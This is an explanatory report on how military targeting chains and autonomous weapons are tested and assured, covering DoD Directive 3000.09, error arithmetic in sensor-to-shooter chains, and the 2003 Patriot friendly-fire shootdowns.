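# Verifying and assuring autonomous weapon targeting and sensor-to-shooter chains

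## How a targeting chain works and what it means to assure one

A targeting chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, strikes it and checks the result. Soldiers mostly call it the kill chain, and the engineers who build it also call it a sensor-to-shooter chain. For most of the twentieth century, people carried information from one step to the next as photographs, map references and radio calls. Software now carries much of that information and makes a growing share of the judgments. Assuring such a chain means giving good grounds, before anyone fires, for believing that its people and software together will hit what they should and nothing else.

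Militaries automate the chain chiefly to save time. In the Second World War, turning aerial photographs into a finished target package could take weeks or months (Newcastle University, 2026). According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*, a fire mission that soldiers coordinate by hand takes 15 to 20 minutes or longer from sighting to first shot, which is now far too slow. In a sworn statement quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that American forces in the 2026 war with Iran used AI to send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, but many teams presumably worked in parallel, so the average can't be used to tell how long anyone spent on a given target.

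### One strike, six steps

The standard steps in a targeting chain are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Each contains at least one decision node, a point where a person or a program turns inputs into a choice that later steps rely on. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive study published in July 2026 by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike through roughly these steps. The study states that advanced militaries already use the technology it depicts, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Its story is designed to show where things go wrong, so it is a good guide to how the parts connect but can't be used to estimate how often they fail.

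Finding means picking out a possible enemy object from everything the sensors record. In the story, a program scans satellite images of a town for changes and has flagged twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Flagging a site is the decision node, and the program makes that decision. Analysts look at the sites it flags and probably never look at the buildings it passed over.

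Fixing a target means establishing exactly where it is and confirming what it is. The military in the story has drawn a geofence, a virtual boundary, around the community centre, and software follows every phone that crosses it. One phone enters and sends a text message. The duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to rely on a machine translation, which contains the words "launching soon" and sets off an emergency protocol. Telecoms records tie the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring program then uses call records, social media and hacked street cameras to rate how likely Christo is to belong to the opposing army. He scores seven out of ten, the threshold at which the program classes people as members. Formally, a person controls this decision node, because an analyst must confirm or reject the rating. But the emergency leaves the analyst only three minutes, so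 the analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the rating.

Command now sends a drone to track the target, which means watching it continuously. The drone's vision software labels trucks, large boxes and four people, whom it classes as military-aged males based on their size and gait. Someone at this node has to decide whether the scene still matches the earlier identification. The analyst accepts the labels without questioning them and concludes that the boxes most likely hold materiel linked to recent attacks.

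In the "target" step, a commander chooses a suitable means of attack, which is a narrower meaning than the word has in ordinary speech. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes prioritisation algorithms that help with this choice. In the story, the analyst urges a strike before the convoy leaves. The commander must decide whether to attack and with what, and the law of war bears on both decisions.

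To engage is to use the weapon. A person may give the order, or a program may pick the object and the moment. Even after a person gives the order, guidance software can still make choices, such as which vehicle in a column to hit.

Assessment is the analysis of what the strike did, and the decision at this node is whether to strike again. Software can help estimate the damage from imagery, and an analyst judges the result. A wrong judgement can cause a mistaken strike to be repeated or recorded as a success. Assessment should also provide evidence of how well the earlier nodes worked, but so far it has provided little. Airwars reviewed hundreds of the American military's civilian harm assessments and reported in March 2026 that they had not examined the technology behind target selection.

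### Who selects the target

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets with no further action from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A decision-support system filters data, makes predictions or recommends actions, and a person then decides whether to act on the output. The system itself releases no weapon. Everything the analyst used against Christo, up to the recommendation to strike, was decision support.

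A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own target after activation, as the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition picks an armoured vehicle to hit. The Pentagon calls the bomb semi-autonomous because a person chose the group. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers matching its stored library, was autonomous. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders worried that the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the area and duration of the search.

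The boundary can shift during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, the directive's wording doesn't settle whether a person has selected those targets.

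The hardware doesn't determine the category either. Just Security cites the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, but whose operator, according to the manufacturer's chief executive, must still make the final decision to engage. The Patriot air defence system has both a manual and an automatic mode. Test results from a mode in which a person approves each shot are weak evidence of how a system will perform in a mode in which nobody does.

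The person standing between the software's error and the harm makes decision support look like the safest of these arrangements, but a hurried operator who approves whatever the software recommends adds little more than a delay. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe the risk from autonomous weapons as direct and the risk from decision support as indirect, because a false identification by a decision support system does damage only if someone believes it and acts on it. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the separation "pretty superficial in practice" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it.

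Both positions can be right, and together they show what evidence to ask for. With an autonomous weapon, the main thing to measure is how often the machine is wrong. With decision support, testers also have to measure how often people catch the machine's errors in the time they actually have, which they can't do by testing the software alone.

### Approval, veto and neither

Degrees of human control can be told apart by what happens if the operator does nothing. With a human "in the loop", the weapon does not attack, because a person must approve first. With a human "on the loop", the attack goes ahead unless a person vetoes it. With neither, the operator's part ends at activation, and the weapon is constrained only by limits that people set beforehand, such as the permitted area, duration and target types.

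A veto is therefore only as useful as the time and information the operator has. An operator who has four seconds to abort but needs ten to read the screen has no useful veto. Requiring approval is a stronger safeguard because the weapon does not fire while the operator delays, but as Christo's three minutes show, a deadline can weaken that safeguard too.

American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials and commentators often say it does. According to Work, the directive doesn't require a human on the loop either. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and sets up a process in which senior officials approve or reject new uses. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, promises that humans will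 always make the final decision to shoot, but his promise is about practice, since the directive would permit other arrangements.

### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Directive 3000.09 calls for verification, validation, and test and evaluation, three terms that even specialists confuse. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that a system which meets its specification also does what its users need in real conditions. Test and evaluation supports both by collecting data on how a system behaves and judging the data against set criteria.

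Suppose a drone carries a camera with software that marks armoured vehicles. The specification states that in daylight, at up to two kilometres, the software may wrongly mark a civilian lorry at most once in 1,000 sightings. To verify the camera, testers show it many lorries under those conditions and count the errors. To validate it, they give it to a drone crew on the kind of terrain where the crew will fight. They may find that it marks burnt-out tanks as often as working ones. The specification never mentioned wrecks, so the camera could pass verification and still lead the crew to waste missiles on them.

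*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) lists questions for testers of a weapon that recognises faces, and most of them also apply to the camera. They include whether the system can detect that a person is wounded or surrendering, whether it takes account of the target's surroundings, and how it responds once the enemy learns to use disguises and decoys. If the specification doesn't cover these points, testers have no requirement on which to fail the system.

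An assurance case ties the results together. It is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. For the camera it might go like this:

- Claim: in daylight and at up to two kilometres, the camera wrongly marks fewer than one civilian lorry in 1,000.
- Evidence: in trials it met 3,000 lorries and marked none of them.
- Argument: if the true error rate were one in 1,000, the chance of a clean run that long would be 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The true rate is therefore probably lower, provided that the trials resembled the place of use and that the army fields the same version of the software.

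The conditions in the claim are the camera's operating envelope, and the case does not cover conditions outside it. The proviso at the end is the weak point. If the testers filmed the same ten lorries 300 times each, they have 3,000 pictures, but the evidence is much closer to ten trials than to 3,000. If all ten lorries were white and those near the front are green, the evidence may be even weaker. A reviewer who checks only the error count will miss both problems.

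The directive supplies the top-level claims for a whole weapon. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, that it stays within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stops or asks for further input, and that its design keeps failures few and limits their consequences. The directive doesn't set a numerical threshold for sufficient confidence.

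### The arithmetic of a chain

Good components don't add up to an equally good chain. Suppose a chain has five decision nodes, each right 98 per cent of the time, and that the errors are independent, so that a mistake at one node makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five are right is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

or about 90 per cent. Roughly one run in ten contains at least one wrong choice. Over 2,000 targets that would be about 190 runs. To get the whole chain to 99 per cent, each node would have to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

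Whether an error at one node leads to a wrong strike depends on the kind of error. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine notes that breaking one link halts the whole chain. A miss does this, because if the software overlooks a tank, nothing further happens to the tank. But if the software mistakes something else for enemy equipment, the chain continues towards the wrong target. The ministry reports that its recognition software identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment in real time. That figure measures misses but not false alarms, which matter most for civilians.

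A later node in the chain should catch a false alarm, but how reliably it does so depends largely on how independent it is of the earlier one. Suppose a translation program gets 2 per cent of messages dangerously wrong, and an analyst who checks the case from separate sources also errs 2 per cent of the time. Both are wrong together in 0.02 × 0.02 of cases, or one in 2,500. Now suppose the analyst works from the translation itself and, when it is wrong, goes along with it half the time. Both are then wrong in 0.02 × 0.5 of cases, or one in 100. The error gets through 25 times as often, even though the translation program's error rate is unchanged.

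Real chains are much closer to the second calculation, because later nodes reuse earlier nodes' output. In the Airwars story, the phrase "launching soon" is the first sign of a threat. It also triggers the emergency that cuts the analyst's review to three minutes, so a single mistranslation would both create the false lead and weaken the check on it. The social media posts that seem to corroborate the lead also reach the analyst through machine translation, but on the screen they look like several pieces of evidence in agreement. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about a real case, uncovered by the Associated Press, in which Israeli forces' translation software rendered an Arabic word for "payment" as something like "payload" and people ended up on a target list as a result, though someone caught the error.

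Conn and colleagues call this spread of errors a "domino effect", and they warn that it also makes causes hard to trace afterwards, because the links between components are not always direct. Good test reports on the translator, the scoring program and the camera separately therefore don't show that the whole chain works. To test the chain, testers have to feed known errors in at the start and count how many come out at the end.

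People working without software also make mistakes, and a fair comparison has to include them. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces, and that human operators made most of those misidentifications. Better software could well bring that number down, but only measuring the whole chain can show whether a particular chain does so.

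### Why learned software is harder to verify

An engineer can write out in full what a programmed rule should do. If a rule aborts an attack outside certain coordinates, for example, the engineer can check each branch of the code against the specification and can sometimes prove that it complies. Developers of a machine learning model instead give it many examples, often with the right answer attached, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit. Nobody could write down what a tank looks like, in pixels, from every angle and in every light, half hidden under a net. Testers therefore have no complete specification to verify the model against and must rely on samples.

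Directive 3000.09 reflects the difference. It makes one senior official responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of a weapon. For AI, it gives officials the much less settled job of working out testable requirements that would put the Pentagon's ethical principles into effect.

Testing on samples can mislead, because a learned model can behave quite differently on data unlike its training data. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) explains that developers commonly split one collection of data at random, then train on one part and test on the other. Both parts come from the same places and months, so a high score shows only that the model works on similar data. In war, conditions change and the data stops resembling the sample, which engineers call data drift. Colijn and Podar give the examples of an army that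 changes its uniforms and a conflict that lasts until its surroundings no longer match the training data. The effects of drift may go unnoticed, as Blanchard and Bruun note that AI can fail in ways its users can barely perceive and that the fault sometimes comes to light only after serious harm.

More data helps up to a point. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that covers every aspect of a battlefield, and they hold that simulations can't fully reproduce one either. They want testing to continue after deployment, through every software update. Ukraine has gone further than most in collecting new data. Its defence ministry has 5 million annotated frames from combat missions, which it regularly updates and opens to developers. Retraining on such data should keep a recognition model closer to current battlefield conditions.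 But each retraining produces a different program, and the old version's test results apply to the new one only to the extent that someone can show the change made no difference.

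## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Hand-written rules can also fail in the field, as those in the American Patriot air defence system did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and missile launchers. On 22 March a battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing the pilot. In another incident, which *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) places two days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

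The Patriots were there to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. They engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine damaged coalition forces. Commanders also had good reason to want fast, automatic fire, because in 1991, as Ding recalls, a Patriot had failed to stop a Scud missile that then killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

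In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator vetoes the shot, as the Army psychologist Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). A contractor's engineer once told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriots work much lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

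### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry into the shootdown.

A battery watching for ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft. The descending Tornado's track met the criteria stored in the battery's computer for identifying anti-radiation missiles. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

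The next check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have caught the error. In an IFF check, a ground unit sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies. The battery sent the encrypted version, Mode 4, and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 successfully before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF signal during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The lack of a reply was weaker evidence of a missile than it appeared, because a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder doesn't reply either.

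That left the decision to the crew, who had about one minute to make it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The crew fired at the Tornado. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

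The rules of engagement allowed the shot, and US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board spread the blame more widely, faulting planners, among other things, for setting the return route without considering the Patriots' locations and missile range.

### The F/A-18

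After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a second look before any shot. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying south after bombing Baghdad. An American early-warning aircraft was tracking them and reporting them as friendly, according to the research organisation CNA (2018). The Patriots were also tracking them but listed them as unknown, and did not match their tracks to those from the early-warning aircraft. The Patriot software then classified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area the unit was defending.

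*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Washington Post, 2004) reports Central Command's findings on how the error spread. One battery told the command centre that it had detected a missile, and the centre labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported one. Because the reports agreed, the operators at all three places became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But both batteries used the same kind of radar and looked at the same stretch of sky, so the second report was far from an independent check.

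According to Hawley, the officer directing the engagement at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare for a shot, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired within seconds. Central Command reported instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If Hawley is right, the precaution that commanders had added after the Tornado shootdown didn't work because its users didn't understand how it interacted with the automatic mode.

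The accounts also disagree about what the radar detected. CNA and Central Command describe a real aircraft mistaken for a missile. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and the interceptor's own seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. Ding offers a possible link between the two accounts. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The difference matters for testing because tighter classification criteria might prevent the system from mistaking an aircraft for a missile, but finding ghost tracks requires running several radars side by side with aircraft overhead, rather than testing a single battery.

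### What the task force found, and who already knew

The Defense Science Board's task force sat from August 2003 to June 2004 and published only a summary of its classified report. It identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification had "performed very poorly". Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's procedures, displays and software were suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. This last shortfall was a failure of validation, not verification, because the software classified the Tornado as its criteria required.

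Much of this was known before the war. The task force noted that Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational testing had revealed the risk of Patriots mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the fault or cover it in operator training. Hawley had described the dangers of relying on automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the war, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

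Hawley nonetheless calls such shootdowns "normal accidents", a term for failures that are inevitable when a system's parts interact in many unexpected ways. Ding accepts that description for the ghost tracks but argues that most of the other failures were preventable. He traces them to the way the Army bought software, in which operators' feedback arrived too late to change the basic design. The earlier warnings support Ding on this point. They also show that finding a fault in a test achieves little unless someone is required to fix it before the system goes to war. Government auditors had reported in the 1980s that the Army went ahead with Patriot production even though tests had found major problems.

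### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

Even without those known faults, the Patriots would have needed an extraordinarily low error rate to avoid hitting a friendly aircraft. The task force counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and 60 Patriot fire units. If every unit had observed every flight once, that would make

41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000 observations.

The real number of observations is uncertain because many flights never came near most batteries, and a battery could assess the same aircraft more than once. The task force put the possible observations "in the millions". The expected number of shootdowns, x, is 2,460,000 times the chance that a single observation ends in a shootdown. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one shootdown is 1 − e⁻ˣ.

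| Chance of a shootdown per observation | Expected shootdowns | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 24.6 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.025 | 2% |

Even at a rate of one fatal error per million observations, the Patriots would on average have shot down two or three friendly aircraft in the month, compared with the two they actually shot down.

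The Patriots mistakenly engaged 2 of 41,000 friendly flights, or 1 in 20,500. They also engaged nine missiles, so friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of their engagements. The second figure is so much higher because friendly flights outnumbered missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very low error rate per flight produced many errors relative to the number of missiles. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. The rarer real missiles are, the larger the share of missile alarms that will be false.

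False alarms were more common than shootdowns. In an article kept by the AI Incident Database, a reporter who was in a Patriot command post describes screens that showed nonexistent missiles and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. Sometimes the system corrected itself. Recording those near misses would have given the Army far more data on the fault than two crashes could.

Suppose testers fire ten target missiles at a Patriot unit while 20 friendly aircraft fly past. They would learn a good deal about whether the unit can hit missiles, but if the chance of a wrongful shootdown is 1 in 20,500 per flight, they would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing one. Even a series of 100 such tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing no wrongful shootdown. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 20,500, testers would need about 61,500 friendly flights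 without a shootdown, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

Flight tests were smaller still. In *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, the Pentagon's test office described five tests between November 2004 and November 2005. Each had one or two missile targets, and the office mentioned no friendly aircraft in any of them. The office wanted simulators that could load a battalion with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft", as well as tests during large joint exercises.

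Sparrow, Tate and colleagues note in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) that testing can't feasibly establish failure odds of one in a million or less. They recommend searching efficiently for the conditions in which a system fails and combining all the available evidence in an assurance argument. The calculation above gives every flight the same risk, but in 2003 an aircraft with a dead transponder descending towards an isolated Patriot battery was in much greater danger than average. Testers could stage that situation a few dozen times and learn more than from thousands of ordinary flights. To estimate the overall risk, they would then need to know how often such situations arise, including how often transponders fail, which the British board wanted investigated for the Tornado.

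### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. No Patriot fired again in that campaign. Hawley notes that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came, since they often leave too little time to ask for approval. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

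The Army also upgraded the software, adjusted the displays and added oversight of engagement decisions. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question the system's classifications. The head of Britain's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

The task force's main remedy for the Patriot itself was more operator control. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have done much with so little time and information, and Hawley considers people very poor at monitoring an automated system for long periods and then stepping in, a weakness related to automation bias. Operator control might be more useful if crews had a better view of the airspace, which the British board thought would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without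 a working IFF.

Evidence that the changes worked is mixed. In 2010 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported on the first operational test to link two simulators and give a battalion a combined air picture from two batteries. The Patriot did better against some threats and worse against others. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script, and that the Army had not substantially lengthened training. Defense News' *Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'* (2018) described a new operator display as the first new look in decades. The Air Force's restrictions also make the Patriot's later combat record harder to interpret, because when a battery isn't allowed to fire, its record can't show whether its software has improved.

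### Air defence since 2003

Air defence still includes automatic engagement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system and the Phalanx gun among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. American policy treats some defensive weapons of this kind separately.

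The connections between systems have changed more. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* reports that the Army has chosen a common command system for its missile defences, starting with the Patriot and the longer-range THAAD. It also predicts that AI will help tell threats apart. A shared air picture would address the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado, but it could also spread one battery's mistake to all the others, as happened on a small scale near Karbala.

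Friendly fire has also occurred where people had more information than the Tornado crew. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one, whose crew ejected. Investigators quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) found that the ship's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*, the cruiser had returned to operations there only three days earlier and had taken no part in planning the strike group's missions. The military news site Militarnyi reports that the investigation also found problems with the ship's friend-or-foe equipment, and that analysts believe the strike group's command had enough information to prevent the shootdown.

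## The Pentagon's approval process for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, nine years after the Patriots of 2003 went to war. It issued an updated version in January 2023. The directive sets design and testing standards for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to approve some of the autonomous ones. It doesn't ban any weapons, though Lawfare notes that many people inside and outside the Pentagon have believed it does. Michael Horowitz, who handled the reissue at the Pentagon, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim was "clarifying the language".

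### Which weapons need senior review

Suppose the Army proposes a drone that would fly to an area of 100 square kilometres, search it for up to an hour and attack any mobile rocket launcher it recognised. The directive covers the drone because it is an armed, guided weapon. (It doesn't cover unarmed drones, mines or cyber weapons.) The directive's flow chart then has four questions, and a yes to any of them exempts the drone from senior review:

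- Has an earlier senior review already covered it, or will the Army use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
- Will it defend crewed platforms or installations against sudden or massed attacks, with an operator supervising and only equipment as targets?
- Will it defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again with an operator supervising and only equipment as targets?
- Will it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, and only to equipment?

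The answer to each question is no. The drone isn't semi-autonomous, because nobody selects particular launchers before activating it. The Army couldn't avoid this by calling "mobile rocket launchers" the target group, because under the 2023 text a specific group is something like a particular formation of tanks, not a type of target. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, compares the two versions line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and considers this the most significant clarification in the new one.

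Three officials must therefore approve the drone before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group of lawyers, testers and planners advises them but has no vote.

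Laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments come before formal development and need no review. In early 2023 even the most advanced American projects, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still at that stage, according to Breaking Defense. But the directive defines fielding as any operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon bought the weapon, so the Army couldn't send a prototype of the drone to war without the second approval.

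### What the officials must find

The first review mostly examines designs and plans, and the second examines what the Army has built and tested.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations of the system, tactics and training show that they can |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits | No separate finding |
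| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate finding |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the chance and the consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
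| Operators | No separate finding | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The finding on non-targets, which is new in 2023, appears only in the first list, which applies while the drone is still a design. Scharre welcomes the finding because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. Officials can examine the same risk before fielding when they consider the test results, but they don't have to make a separate finding that the finished drone is as safe for bystanders as its designers promised.

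The finding on testing is also loosely worded. It requires that tests "assess" performance and reliability, so read strictly, a thorough test would satisfy it even if the results were mediocre. Any minimum standard for those results would have to come from elsewhere. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and the test office, DOT&E, must judge whether the systems it oversees have met the standards for testing.

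### Testing, retesting and stopping

The directive's section on verification and testing applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, look for unexpected behaviour, check how well its software resists cyber attack and confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms using new data. For the drone, a realistic test would need jamming, decoy launchers and civilian lorries about the size of a launcher.

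After the first operational tests, the rules for retesting depend partly on the system's operating states. The drone might have five: transit, search, track, attack and return. A state transition matrix shows which states can lead to which. Five states allow 5 × 4 = 20 possible transitions, and designers would block most of them, including any jump straight from search to attack. If an update adds a sixth state, in which the drone waits for an operator's answer, the total rises to 6 × 5 = 30, and designers have ten more transitions to permit or block. The directive provides for tests of each new state, and a changed matrix may require retesting the whole system. According to Hawley, the F/A-18 shootdown came from an overlooked transition of this kind, when an officer readied a launcher in automatic mode.

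Retraining the drone's recognition software is harder to classify, because the new version could mistake different lorries for launchers while the operating states stayed the same. A broader rule requires that any change after the first operational tests be followed by enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. If the new algorithms differ "substantially" from the approved ones and so fall outside the scope of the approval, the drone also needs two new senior reviews. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential. The directive doesn't define "substantially", but the Army can ask the working group whether a change qualifies.

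DOT&E directs much of this retesting, and the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

Under the rule, the drone would have to stop or ask for input when its hour ran out or it reached the edge of its area. The 2012 text limited only the time. Scharre takes the added limit on area to mean that the Pentagon can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. If an enemy jams the radio link, the drone can't ask for input and has to stop. False navigation signals from an enemy would be worse, because the drone could leave its area while its computer still placed it inside. Testers would have to check how accurately the drone tracks its position under attack, as well as whether it stops at the boundary.

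### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive stated that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. The 2023 version states that they will "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do so, which Scharre calls "a softer requirement".

The directive's requirement to minimise failures is weaker than a requirement to prevent them, but closer to what testing can deliver, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a drone will never mistakenly attack a lorry. According to the directive's glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, but it ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended attack, so a drone that searches for targets near a town should need stronger evidence than one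 that does so over open desert.

The change is also incomplete, because the stated purpose of the 2023 section on testing is still to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. A programme manager and a critic could therefore each quote wording that supports their position.

### Exemptions and the waiver

The exemption for defending crewed ships and bases exists because missiles can arrive faster than a person can approve each shot. A Patriot, the kind of weapon involved in the 2003 shootdowns, doesn't need senior review today if it defends a base against missiles in automatic mode with an operator supervising. The exemption is limited to weapons that target equipment, which rules out targeting people but not vehicles or aircraft with people in them. This limit therefore wouldn't have excluded the Tornado.

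In 2023 the Pentagon widened this exemption. The 2012 text required supervisors to be with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. They can now be elsewhere on a network. Breaking Defense points out that if the network fails, the supervisor can't see what is happening or give orders, but the weapon may still fire. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let an operator intervene, but it leaves unclear whether a weapon that has lost its connection still qualifies.

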